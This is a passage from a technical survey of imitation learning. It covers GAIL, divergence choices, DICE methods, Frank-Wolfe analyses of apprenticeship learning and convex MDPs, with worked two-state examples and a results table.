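To derive it, insert the penalty into the definition of the conjugate. Each state-action pair contributes

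(d − d_E)c + d_E · [c + ln(1 − eᶜ)] = d·c + d_E · ln(1 − eᶜ).

Now let D = eᶜ, a number between 0 and 1. The contribution becomes d ln D + d_E ln(1 − D), which is the score of a classifier for telling the learner's pairs from the expert's. Here D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner. The best classifier has D = d/(d + d_E), which makes the total equal to the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus ln 4. This divergence is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences of the two occupancy measures from their average, though many texts use half this sum. It is zero only if the learner matches the expert exactly.

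### Generative adversarial imitation learning

GAIL, the resulting algorithm, borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy network produces behaviour and the classifier is called the discriminator. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
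2. Adjust the discriminator to increase ln D on these pairs and ln(1 − D) on the expert's.
3. Adjust the policy to reduce its expected total cost, with ln D as the cost of each pair.

For the third step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They could also subtract a multiple of the causal entropy from the cost. The algorithm has to run the policy in the environment, but it doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

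Suppose the learner in the two-state example always stays in A. The best discriminator then has D = 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3 for staying in A and D = 0 for leaving A, which only the expert does. Leaving therefore has a much lower cost, so the next policy leaves A more often. As the occupancy measures approach each other, D approaches 1/2 everywhere and the difference in cost between actions disappears.

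The theorem covers finite MDPs and exact optimisation. GAIL takes partial steps with neural networks, so the evidence that it works is experimental.

### The experiments of 2016

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. They trained an expert on each task's true reward and recorded its runs, with about 50 state-action pairs per recording. The table gives average scores (higher is better) for the smallest and largest numbers of recordings.

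| Task | Recordings | Cloning | GAIL | Random actions | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 / 10 | 72 / 177 | 200 / 200 | 19 | 200 |
| Acrobot | 1 / 10 | −131 / −95 | −77 / −79 | −200 | −75 |
| Mountain car | 1 / 10 | −137 / −123 | −102 / −101 | −200 | −99 |
| Reacher | 4 / 18 | −11.0 / −4.8 | −67.2 / −8.3 | −43.2 | −4.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 / 25 | −494 / 3,719 | 4,516 / 4,840 | −282 | 4,463 |
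| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 51 / 3,384 | 3,614 / 3,561 | 14 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 / 25 | 32 / 1,599 | 4,878 / 6,832 | 1 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 / 25 | 1,612 / 3,236 | 3,187 / 4,133 | −70 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 1,397 / 5,661 | 10,201 / 10,362 | 123 | 9,575 |

GAIL did far better than behaviour cloning on the walking and running tasks, especially with few recordings. The exception was Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target. With four recordings, GAIL did worse than random actions on this task, and adding a small entropy term only raised its score to −32.4.

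Ho and Ermon also tested neural-network versions of the 2004 and 2007 methods. Both did worse than random actions on Ant. In their results, the 2004 method scored slightly higher than GAIL in three of the four tests on mountain car, one of the three classic tasks at the top of the table, although Ho and Ermon wrote that GAIL always did better than every alternative on those tasks.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Ho and Ermon trained cloning on only 70 per cent of the recordings and used the rest to decide when to stop, which leaves little training data when there are four recordings. Cloning's results were also erratic. On Walker it scored 5,947 with 11 recordings but 1,264 with 18. Ho and Ermon repeated the training from several random starting points only for the classic tasks and Reacher, so chance may account for some of the differences on the other tasks.

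GAIL also had access to the environment during training, which cloning did not. For Humanoid it generated 75 million state-action pairs, compared with about 4,000 in the smallest set of demonstrations. Ho and Ermon acknowledged that this was comparable to what TRPO needs to train an expert from the true reward, so GAIL reduced the need for demonstrations and reward design but not for interaction with the environment.

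### Which distance to minimise

Many later methods kept the structure of GAIL and changed the distance. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, and Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, independently described these methods as minimising different f-divergences. An f-divergence applies a convex function f to the ratio d_E/d at each pair and averages the results over d. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found, for any given f-divergence, a penalty ψ that produces it, so Ho and Ermon's theorem applies to these methods.

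If the learner can match the expert exactly, every distance in the table below is zero at the same point. The choice of distance matters when the learner can only approximate the expert because its policy network is too simple or it has too little data. The last two columns compare the two-state expert with an agent that always stays in A and one that tosses a fair coin at every step.

| Distance | What it punishes | Data it needs | Always stay | Coin toss |
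|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation: half the sum of \|d − d_E\| | Too much and too little time, equally | Samples from both; Ke and colleagues link it to DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in states the learner visits | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Forward KL: average of ln(d_E/d) over d_E | Leaving out anything the expert does | Samples from both; cloning uses a version for actions alone, which needs only the expert's recordings | Infinite | 0.22 |
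| Reverse KL: average of ln(d/d_E) over d | Doing anything the expert never does | Expert recordings and the learner's runs, or stored data with DICE | 0.69 | Infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | Both, but never by more than ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | Expert recordings and the learner's runs | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Wasserstein: least cost of moving one distribution onto the other | Distance from the expert's behaviour | Samples from both, and a cost for moving between pairs | 0.275 | 0.025 |

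The expert sometimes leaves A but never leaves B. The agent that always stays never leaves A, so its forward KL divergence is infinite. The coin-tosser sometimes leaves B, so its reverse KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein figures assume that a change of state costs 1 and a change of action alone costs 0.1.

Ke and colleagues illustrate the difference with an expert who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right the other half. Their learner's policy is a bell curve of fixed width over steering angles, so it cannot have two peaks. Under forward KL, the policy must cover both sides, so its peak falls in the middle and the learner frequently hits the tree. The learner avoids the tree under reverse KL because its policy settles on one side. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) reports that researchers often prefer reverse KL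 for imitation because of this danger with forward KL. However, reverse KL can drop behaviour that matters. If an expert usually drives on but occasionally brakes for a pedestrian, a learner that never brakes gets only a small penalty.

The two 2019 papers classify GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence differently. Ke and colleagues group it with forward KL, because in their experiments policies trained with it also steered between the alternatives. Ghasemipour and colleagues group it with reverse KL, because they consider it more likely than cloning to settle on one alternative. Neither grouping strictly follows from the definition, since Jensen-Shannon gives both errors a finite penalty. Some of the confusion is about the reward. GAIL's cost is ln D, but Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, present GAIL with the reward ln(d_E/d), which minimises reverse KL. Ghasemipour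 and colleagues attribute that reward to a later method, AIRL.

They also asked whether the direction of the KL divergence explains why adversarial methods beat cloning. They built a method that minimises forward KL between whole occupancy measures and compared it with cloning, which uses forward KL on actions alone. They concluded that matching the expert's states contributed most to the advantage. *f-GAIL* (2020) learns the f-divergence from the demonstrations instead of fixing it in advance.

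All these divergences, unlike Wasserstein, compare the two distributions pair by pair. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* why this causes trouble early in training, when the learner often visits states the expert never did. If the two have no pairs in common, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is ln 4 whether the learner is one step away from the expert's route or a thousand, and the discriminator may give almost no indication of which way to go. Wasserstein distance, by contrast, falls as the learner gets closer. It also fits Ho and Ermon's formula, with ψ = 0 for costs that differ between any two pairs by at most the distance between them, and ψ infinite for all other costs.

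The designer has to choose how to measure the distance between states. Zhu and colleagues suggest using joint movements for a robot arm, travel distance for navigation, or distance in a learned representation. A poor choice will make harmless differences look large or dangerous ones look small, which brings back some of the difficulty of choosing features.

### Matching occupancies from stored data

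GAIL needs fresh runs after every update, because its discriminator compares the expert with the current policy. Reusing old runs saves data but compares the expert with a mixture of past policies. The DICE family (short for distribution correction estimation) uses duality to remove the need for fresh runs. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, introduced a member of this family for imitation, ValueDICE. It minimises reverse KL, starting from the identity

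−KL(d ‖ d_E) = min over x of { ln E_E[exp(x)] − E_d[x] },

where x assigns a number to every state-action pair, and E_E and E_d are averages over the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures. The best x is ln(d/d_E), plus any constant. Only the last term requires fresh runs.

Kostrikov and colleagues replace x with the difference between a function ν(s, a) and its expected discounted value one step later:

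x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the current policy chooses a′. Any x has this form, with ν the expected discounted total of x from that pair onwards. Multiplying the flow constraints by ν and summing over all pairs gives

E_d[ν(s, a)] = (1 − γ) E₀[ν(s₀, a₀)] + γ E_d[ν(s′, a′)],

where E₀ is an average over start states and the policy's first actions. So E_d[x] = (1 − γ) E₀[ν(s₀, a₀)], and the learner's occupancy measure drops out. What remains is

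max over π, min over ν of { ln E_E[exp(ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)])] − (1 − γ) E₀[ν(s₀, a₀)] }.

Recorded expert transitions and a sample of start states are enough to estimate this. No separate reinforcement learning step is needed, because ν already serves as a value function for the cost function ln(d/d_E).

The derivation has a coverage condition, which requires the logarithm of d/d_E to stay within fixed bounds. The learner and the expert must therefore visit the same pairs, with frequencies that do not differ too much. In the two-state example, the coin-tosser violates this condition when it leaves B, and the agent that always stays violates it by never leaving A. With a few recordings of a large task, almost any learner will reach pairs missing from the data. The policy also appears in the objective only at start states and at states that follow a recorded action, so it gets no direct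 training at other states.

Kostrikov and colleagues therefore mix the learner's past data into both occupancy measures, with a weight of 10 per cent. An exact match, if one is possible, still minimises the objective. On a small ring of states, with demonstrations in only three of them, ValueDICE learned to return to the expert's states from all the others. On simulated robots with a single demonstration, it matched or beat the best earlier method of this kind on every task except Walker, where it was slightly worse. Cloning usually failed with one demonstration but matched the expert with ten.

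*SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) objects that mixing in past data changes the original problem, which can change the best compromise when a finite set of recordings makes an exact match impossible. It also points out that small batches of data give biased gradients, because the average is inside a logarithm. Kostrikov and colleagues had found this bias harmless in their tests. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021), which proposes a competing method, reports that on HalfCheetah, ValueDICE was sensitive to which algorithm had produced the demonstrations and sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

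DemoDICE, which Kim and colleagues published in 2022, uses a larger stored dataset that includes imperfect behaviour. In the account of Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, it minimises

KL(d ‖ d_E) + α KL(d ‖ d_U)

subject to the flow constraints, where d_U is the occupancy measure of all the stored data and α > 0 controls how close the learner stays to them. This is a convex problem in d. Let r = ln(d_E/d_U). Rearranging the logarithms turns the problem into maximising E_d[r] − (1 + α) KL(d ‖ d_U). With a multiplier ν(s) for each state's flow constraint, define

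A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s).

For fixed ν, the best d is proportional to d_U · exp(A/(1 + α)). Substituting this back leaves an unconstrained problem in ν alone:

min over ν of { (1 − γ) E₀[ν(s₀)] + (1 + α) ln E_U[exp(A(s, a)/(1 + α))] }.

Both averages come from stored data. Once ν is known, the learner clones the stored actions, weighting each one by exp(A/(1 + α)).

The solution can only reweight pairs in the store, so the store must cover every pair the learner will need. If it contains no example of leaving A, reweighting cannot create one. Strictly, a pair that the expert never visits also gets no weight, because r = −∞, so the imperfect data could not help the learner recover from mistakes. In practice, a classifier estimates r and gives such pairs finite values, so whether the learner can use them to return to the expert's path depends on how the classifier generalises.

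### Learning from states without actions

Recordings often contain no actions. A video shows where a person's hand goes but not the forces in the muscles. Even when someone guides a robot's arm by hand, recording the motor commands can be hard. Burnwal and colleagues survey methods that learn only from the sequence of states.

These methods match either the share of time in each state or the share of each transition from one state to the next. Both are linear functions of the occupancy measure, so a convex distance between the agent's shares and the expert's still gives a convex problem. The two choices can lead to different policies. In the two-state example, matching state shares allows any agent with p = (1 + q)/3, including the coin-tosser. Matching transitions identifies the expert's policy, because a move from A to B shows that the agent switched. Some ambiguity remains when several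 actions can cause the same transition.

According to Burnwal and colleagues, methods usually match transitions when expert and learner have the same dynamics. If the dynamics differ, the learner may be unable to reproduce the expert's transitions, so methods match state shares instead. For example, a slow robot cannot copy each step of a fast one, and even two robots of the same model can differ because of a fault, a low battery or a heavier load. If the learner has no access to the environment, it also needs stored runs of its own that include actions, since the expert's states alone do not show which action leads to which state.

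Neither kind of matching keeps the full order of events. Zhu and colleagues call the simplest version a "bag of states", because it records which states occurred but not when. Optimal transport can take some of the order into account if the transport cost depends on time, or if the method compares only states from similar points in the two runs.

In 2026, Chu and colleagues proposed AdaptDICE, which extends DemoDICE to an expert whose states, actions and dynamics all differ from the learner's. It learns a translation from the learner's states and actions to those of a source system with plentiful data, such as a simulator. It then combines the DemoDICE weights from both systems, relying more on whichever currently has the smaller estimated error. The learner still needs stored runs of its own, including at least one expert demonstration with actions. Chu and colleagues report consistent improvements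 over earlier methods in simulated tests, and they prove convergence for finitely many states and actions.

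## From 2019: Imitation as one case of the convex MDP

Nearly all the methods described so far minimise a convex function over the occupancy polytope, though they differ in how they measure distance and how they search. From 2019, researchers used this common form to apply convergence rates and faster algorithms from convex optimisation, and to treat imitation, exploration and constrained control as cases of one problem, the convex MDP.

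### The projection method is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm

Projected gradient descent minimises a convex function over a convex set by taking a step downhill and, if the step leaves the set, moving to the nearest point inside it. Finding that point is impractical for feature expectations, because their polytope can have a corner for every deterministic policy.

Frank and Wolfe published a method in 1956 that never has to return to the set. Each round replaces the function by its tangent plane at the current point, finds the corner of the set where this plane is lowest, and moves part of the way towards that corner. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, showed that Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm is this method applied to

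h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖²,

where x is the current average of feature expectations and μ_E is the expert's. The steps correspond as follows:

- The gradient of h is x − μ_E. Its negative, μ_E − x, is the vector of reward weights in the projection algorithm.
- The corner where the tangent plane is lowest belongs to the policy with the highest return under this reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning finds it.
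- The best distance to move is the one that minimises h along the line to the new corner. This gives the projection algorithm's formula for λ.

The algorithm therefore projects the expert's point onto a line and never projects onto the polytope. If μ_E is an estimate from a few recordings, it may lie outside the polytope, and the formula may give a λ above 1. The algorithm must then reduce λ to 1, because no mixed policy would achieve the new point otherwise.

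The max-margin algorithm is also a variant of Frank-Wolfe, called "fully corrective", which recomputes the weights of all earlier policies in every round. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) states that this variant has a better theoretical rate and that Abbeel and Ng observed this in practice. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, however, the projection version was slightly faster.

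### Convergence rates and away steps

As before, D is the largest distance between two achievable points, at most √k/(1 − γ). By the standard theorem for Frank-Wolfe, h exceeds its minimum by at most 2D²/(t + 1) after t rounds. If the expert's point is achievable, the minimum is zero and the distance to the expert is at most 2D/√(t + 1), so about 4D²/ε² rounds are enough to get within ε. This bound doesn't have the logarithm in Abbeel and Ng's. With k = 64, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, it gives about 26,000 rounds instead of 56,000.

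We can do better still with the inequality from 2004, which limits the new distance x′ to xD/√(D² + x²). Squaring and inverting it gives

1/x′² ≥ 1/x² + 1/D².

So 1/x² rises by at least 1/D² in every round, and after t rounds the distance is at most D/√t. This gives 6,400 rounds for the same values. The earlier estimate of 56,000 was higher because it applied the slowest rate of progress to every round. All these bounds still grow as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

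The method is slow to discard a policy because each round only multiplies the policy's old weight by 1 − λ, and λ shrinks as the search gets closer to the target. In the two-state example, suppose that every state-action pair has its own feature, so the target is the expert's whole occupancy measure. The search starts from "always switch". The expert lies on the opposite side of the triangle, halfway between "always stay" and "switch, then stay in B", so the final mixture should give "always switch" no weight. The first round moves 4/7 of the way towards "always stay", and the second moves 5/18 of the way towards "switch, then stay in B", which leaves "always switch" with 31 per cent of the weight. The third round moves towards "always stay" again and reduces this only to 26 per cent.

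Wolfe proposed the away step as a remedy in 1970. In each round, the algorithm finds a good policy to add and the worst policy in its current mixture. It then moves either toward the first or directly away from the second, whichever reduces h more steeply. In the third round of the example, it moves away from "always switch", whose weight drops from 31 to 10 per cent. The distance to the expert falls from 0.20 to 0.09, whereas an ordinary step would reduce it only to 0.16. A long enough away step removes a policy from the mixture.

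With away steps, h shrinks at least as fast as exp(−κt), where

κ = C²/(8D²) ≥ (1 − γ)²C²/(8k).

This is called linear convergence. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but it also depends on C, the facial distance of the polytope. C is the smallest distance between any face and the convex hull of the corners not on that face, so it is small for a thin polytope. In the two-state triangle, C is 0.60 and D is 1.25, which guarantees that h falls by just under 3 per cent per round. The away step in the example reduced h by 82 per cent.

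The guarantee can be weak in larger problems. If D is 800, the largest value possible for 64 features and γ = 0.99, and C is a tenth of D, then reducing the distance from 800 to 10 takes up to 800 · ln(6,400), or about 7,000 rounds. This is slightly more than the 6,400 guaranteed without away steps. If C is a hundredth of D, the bound is 100 times larger. The linear rate is therefore most useful for high accuracy. Zahavy and colleagues left open how to bound C from the properties of an MDP.

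Plain Frank-Wolfe also converges linearly if the expert's point is in the interior of the polytope. But an expert who is optimal for some non-trivial reward is on the boundary, and an estimate of the expert's point may be outside the polytope.

The researchers compared the two versions on a 5 by 5 gridworld and a simulated three-lane highway, repeating each experiment ten times. The version with away steps clearly did better in both, over 100 rounds on the grid and 50 on the highway. These were small tests, and both versions estimated feature expectations from simulated runs and trained policies with limited computation. The advantage grew when the researchers used more computation to make the estimates and policies more accurate.

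They also analysed a version for learners who have only a simulator. It keeps the 1/t rate for h if the number of simulated runs grows with the square of the round number. Round 1,000 then needs about 250,000 times as many runs as round 1.

### From a convex function to a game

Frank-Wolfe works for any smooth convex function, not only squared distance. In 2019, Hazan and colleagues used it for pure exploration, where an agent without a reward tries to visit all states as evenly as possible. Zahavy and colleagues then gave a general method for the convex MDP,

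minimise f(d) over all d in the occupancy polytope,

which uses ordinary reinforcement learning as a subroutine.

Reinforcement learning can only handle a linear objective, r·d. The Fenchel conjugate from Ho and Ermon's theorem supplies one. Since f*(λ) is the largest value of λ·y − f(y) over all y, λ·d − f*(λ) is the highest plane with slope λ that nowhere rises above f. A convex function without jumps is the upper envelope of these planes:

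f(d) = max over λ of { λ·d − f*(λ) }.

If f(d) is ½‖d − d_E‖², its conjugate is f*(λ) = λ·d_E + ½‖λ‖², so

f(d) = max over λ of { λ·(d − d_E) − ½‖λ‖² }.

The maximum is at λ = d − d_E, the gradient of f. If f is the unsquared norm, f*(λ) is λ·d_E when the dual norm of λ is at most 1, and infinite otherwise. The formula then becomes the largest difference in cost between learner and expert over a limited set of cost functions, as in the earlier games.

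Substituting the formula into the convex MDP gives

min over d of f(d) = min over d, max over λ of L(d, λ) = max over λ, min over d of L(d, λ),

with L(d, λ) = λ·d − f*(λ). The minimax theorem allows the swap because both sets are convex, the polytope is also closed and bounded, and L is linear in d and concave in λ. Ho and Ermon used the same kind of swap for imitation, and here it applies to any convex objective.

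The two sides of this game are the cost player, who chooses λ, and the policy player, who chooses d. Once λ is fixed, f*(λ) is a constant that the policy player cannot affect, and minimising λ·d is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward −λ. This leads to a meta-algorithm, which Zahavy and colleagues adapted from work by Abernethy and Wang:

1. The cost player chooses λₖ using the occupancy measures from earlier rounds.
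2. The policy player runs a reinforcement learning algorithm with the reward −λₖ and returns an occupancy measure dₖ.
3. After K rounds of steps 1 and 2, the output is the average d̄ of all the dₖ.

### Why the average is a solution

A player's regret is the difference between its average result over the K rounds and the result of the best single choice, made in hindsight and kept for all rounds. Let ε_K be an upper bound on the policy player's regret and δ_K an upper bound on the cost player's. Write λ̄ for the average of the λₖ, and d* for an optimal occupancy measure. Then

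f(d̄) = max over λ of L(d̄, λ)

= max over λ of the average of L(dₖ, λ)

≤ average of L(dₖ, λₖ) + δ_K

≤ min over d of the average of L(d, λₖ) + ε_K + δ_K

≤ min over d of L(d, λ̄) + ε_K + δ_K

≤ L(d*, λ̄) + ε_K + δ_K

≤ f(d*) + ε_K + δ_K.

The first line is the formula for f, and the second holds because L is linear in d. The third and fourth lines apply the definition of regret to each player in turn. The fifth follows because L is concave in λ, so its value at the average λ is at least the average of its values. The last line uses the formula for f again, since f(d*) is the maximum of L(d*, λ) over all λ.

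The error of the average is therefore at most the sum of the two regrets. For standard algorithms, both regrets shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so the error does too. (The paper's printed definitions of the two players' losses have their arguments the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.)

The theorem does not cover the last policy, and the two-state example shows why. Let the objective be half the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's state shares, and let the cost player use the gradient at the average so far. If the policy player starts with "always stay" and chooses it in every tie, it alternates forever between this policy and "switch, then stay in B", as in the MWAL example.

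Each policy in this sequence has a squared distance of 0.125 from the expert. Their average matches the expert exactly after an even number of rounds, and its squared distance is 0.125/K² after an odd number K of rounds. GAIL and related methods normally keep only the latest policy network, so this theorem does not apply to the policy they return.

### The players behind earlier methods

A simple cost player is "follow the leader", which picks the λ that would have been best over all earlier rounds. The sum of L(dⱼ, λ) over the k − 1 earlier rounds is (k − 1)(λ·d̄ − f*(λ)), where d̄ is the average of the dⱼ. This is largest when λ is the gradient of f at d̄. Online mirror descent instead moves only a limited distance from the previous λ. With Euclidean distance it is gradient ascent on λ, and with a distance based on entropy it becomes the multiplicative-weights rule of MWAL.

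The policy player can give a best response by solving the reinforcement learning problem completely. It receives λₖ before it acts, so its regret is never positive. It can instead update its policy once per round, which takes much less computation. Zahavy and colleagues prove regret bounds for one such algorithm, UCRL2, and cite similar bounds for mirror descent policy optimisation (MDPO), which is related to the TRPO method in GAIL.

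The table shows some of the pairs that Zahavy and colleagues identify.

| Objective f(d) | Cost player | Policy player | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| −r·d | Follow the leader | Any reinforcement learning method | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Squared distance from d_E | Follow the leader | Best response | Projection algorithm, 2004 |
| Largest absolute difference from d_E | Mirror descent | Best response | MWAL, 2007 |
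| Largest difference in cost over a set of cost functions | Mirror descent | MDPO | Online apprenticeship learning, a form of Wasserstein GAIL |
| KL(d ‖ d_E) | Follow the leader | Policy updates | GAIL, according to the paper's table |
| Negative entropy of d | Follow the leader | Best response | Pure exploration, 2019 |
| Linear cost under a linear constraint | Mirror descent | Policy updates | Constrained MDPs |

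Two of these entries need correcting. The largest absolute difference penalises a learner for exceeding the expert, whereas MWAL minimises the largest shortfall, so it can outperform the expert.

The other is GAIL, whose own paper uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Elsewhere in their paper, Zahavy and colleagues derive GAIL from the average KL divergence of the learner and the expert from their midpoint, and this is half the Jensen-Shannon divergence as defined earlier. The cost confirms it. The gradient of the full divergence with respect to d(s, a) is

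ln(2d/(d + d_E)) = ln D + ln 2,

where D is the output of the best discriminator. The constant ln 2 affects all policies equally, which leaves GAIL's cost, ln D. For KL(d ‖ d_E), the gradient is ln(d/d_E) + 1, a different cost.

The same approach also handles convex constraints g(d) ≤ 0. A multiplier m ≥ 0 adds m·g(d) to the objective, and the cost player increases m while the policy violates the constraint. Suppose the two-state learner must match the expert as closely as possible while spending at most 0.2 of its time in B. The best it can do is (0.8, 0.2). At that point, the matching term gives a reward of −0.05 in A and 0.05 in B. The multiplier is 0.1, which lowers the reward in B to −0.05. The rewards are then equal, so the learner has no incentive to shift time between the states.

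### No fixed reward singles out the expert

The costs in this game change from round to round. The simpler approach of finding the right reward once and training a single policy on it is impossible with the two-state expert, who leaves A with probability 1/3 and then stays in B.

For the expert to be optimal, a reward that depends only on the state would have to be constant. Letting the reward also depend on the action helps only a little. Under any reward r(s, a), the expert's return is the average of the returns of "always stay" and "switch, then stay in B". If the expert is optimal, so are both of these policies and every other policy that stays in B. For example, a penalty for switching in B makes exactly these policies optimal, so a learner maximizing this reward would never leave B but could leave A with any probability.

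Zahavy and colleagues prove that maximising a fixed reward does not solve every convex MDP. Every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but some convex objectives, such as negative entropy, have no deterministic minimiser in some MDPs. Finding the best λ doesn't help, because in the example it is zero. In such cases, reward is enough only if it can change during training or if the objective includes another term, such as Ho and Ermon's entropy term.

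### The cost of learning from experience

The regret bounds concern the number of rounds, but an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities also needs samples from the environment. According to Zahavy and colleagues, finding an approximate best response in every round takes on the order of 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴ samples, depending on the cost player. UCRL2 needs only about 1/ε², because it makes one update per round and reuses its data. It is optimistic about transitions it has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring.

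These figures apply when the cost player knows the true occupancy measure of every policy. In practice it has to estimate these measures, and Zahavy and colleagues only conjectured that 1/ε² would still be possible. In *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues (2025) gave the first algorithm with near-optimal regret for runs of fixed length and initially unknown transitions. It achieves the 1/ε² dependence when the problem is small enough to list every state. They also handled a harder case in which the learner sees only the value of the objective after each run.

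The experiment in the 2021 paper tested exploration, not imitation. In the Deep Sea task, an agent must take exactly the right sequence of actions to get the only positive reward. Impala, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, performed poorly. Zahavy and colleagues then required the entropy of Impala's occupancy measure to be at least half the maximum possible and let a cost player adjust the reward. The modified agent did about as well as bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for such problems. They describe the result as a proof of concept, obtained with a basic agent and no tuning.

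In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues used the gradient as a reward in more complex simulations. They reversed the sign of Abbeel and Ng's reward, so that policies moved away from each other's feature expectations while still performing the task well. A simulated walker learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, and with its legs spread. The theorem gives no guarantee here because maximising a distance is not a convex problem, but the experiment shows that neural networks can follow a reward that keeps changing.

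### Convexity is lost in the parameters of a neural network

The theory is about occupancy measures, but in practice an agent adjusts a policy's parameters, and the objective is generally not convex in those parameters. Milosevic and Scherf add that methods for nonlinear objectives in deep reinforcement learning remain largely unexplored.

The best reply comes from hidden convexity. Suppose that the current policy has occupancy measure d and the best one has d*. Moving a small fraction α of the way along the straight line from d to d* gives an achievable occupancy measure, and by convexity

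f((1 − α)d + αd*) ≤ (1 − α)f(d) + αf(d*).

So a small step always reduces the error by at least the fraction α. If a small change in the parameters can produce this step, gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum, even though the objective is not convex in the parameters.

Computing the gradient is no harder than in ordinary reinforcement learning. By the chain rule, the gradient of f with respect to the policy is the negative of the policy gradient for the fixed reward −∇f(d). The learner computes this reward for its current policy, takes a small gradient step, and recomputes it. This is follow the leader, except that it uses only the latest policy instead of the average.

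The crucial question is whether a small change of parameters suffices. In the two-state example, suppose the policy switches in A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the only parameter, and then stays in B. The share of time in B is p/(1 + p). The gradient of the squared distance is zero only at p = 1/3, where the learner matches the expert, so there are no false optima. But the gradient is close to zero when the policy is nearly deterministic. At p = 0.999 the learner's share of time in B is three times as far from the expert's as at p = 0.5, yet the gradient with respect to θ is about 150 times smaller.

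Recent theorems therefore come with conditions. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) proves that the last policy of a policy-gradient method reaches the global optimum without any averaging. The proof assumes a softmax policy and a map from parameters to occupancy measures with a well-behaved inverse near every point. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the general problem non-convex, but gives a global guarantee for an algorithm that searches the polytope directly when the states are few enough to list and the transitions are known. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (2026) relies on the same equivalence between a non-convex problem over policies and a convex one over distributions. A large neural network does not obviously satisfy the conditions of any of these results, because many settings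 of its parameters give the same policy and it may be unable to represent the best one.

Hidden convexity can fail even without a neural network. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) considers a learner that is unsure which of several environments it is in and must use the same policy in all of them. Suppose switching works every time in one version of the two-state example and only half the time in another. A policy that tries to switch with probability p and then stays in B spends p/(1 + p) of its time there in the first environment and p/(2 + p) in the second. This gives the pair (0, 0) for p = 0 and (1/2, 1/3) for p = 1. Their midpoint, (1/4, 1/6), would require p = 1/3 in the first environment and p = 2/5 in the second. No single p gives both values, so the set of achievable pairs is not convex.

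A mixed policy achieves the midpoint because a coin toss at the start of the run averages the occupancy measures in both environments. But we can no longer replace it with a single stationary policy that works in both. In the 2025 paper, global convergence holds only in the limit, when the learner has enough data to know which environment it is in.

### Most problems are too large for a table

The exact convex problem in occupancy space has one unknown for every state-action pair. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2022) reduces the number of unknowns while keeping the problem convex. It minimises the sum of absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations. This sum is the most by which the learner's cost can exceed the expert's if each feature's weight in the true cost lies between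 −1 and 1.

Their approximation has three parts:

- They write the occupancy measure as a weighted combination of n chosen vectors, so the only unknowns are n weights.
- Such a combination may violate the flow constraints or contain negative entries, so they add a penalty for each violation.
- They never compute the full gradient. Each step samples one state and one state-action pair, and estimates the gradient of the penalties from these.

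At the end, they set any negative entries to zero and divide by each state's total to get a policy. In their unscaled units, the total difference between this policy's occupancy measure and the original vector is at most

(2 · total of the negative entries + total violation of the flow constraints) / (1 − γ).

The numbers of steps and demonstrations in their theorem depend on n, not directly on the number of states. But the constants depend on how well the sampling probabilities fit the chosen vectors, and a poor fit can make these constants grow with the size of the problem.

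The theorem compares the result with the best combination of the chosen vectors, but adds that combination's total constraint violation, multiplied by at least 1/ε, to the bound. If the total violation is 0.01, this term is at least 0.1 at ε = 0.1 and at least 1 at ε = 0.01. Asking for more accuracy, which means a smaller ε, can therefore weaken the bound unless some combination nearly satisfies the constraints. Someone has to choose vectors that allow such a combination, and Kamoutsi and colleagues report no experiments showing how hard this is. The method also uses the transition probabilities.

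Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, dropped this last requirement. (Maximising a concave utility is the same as minimising a convex cost.) They assume that

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M ψ(s′),

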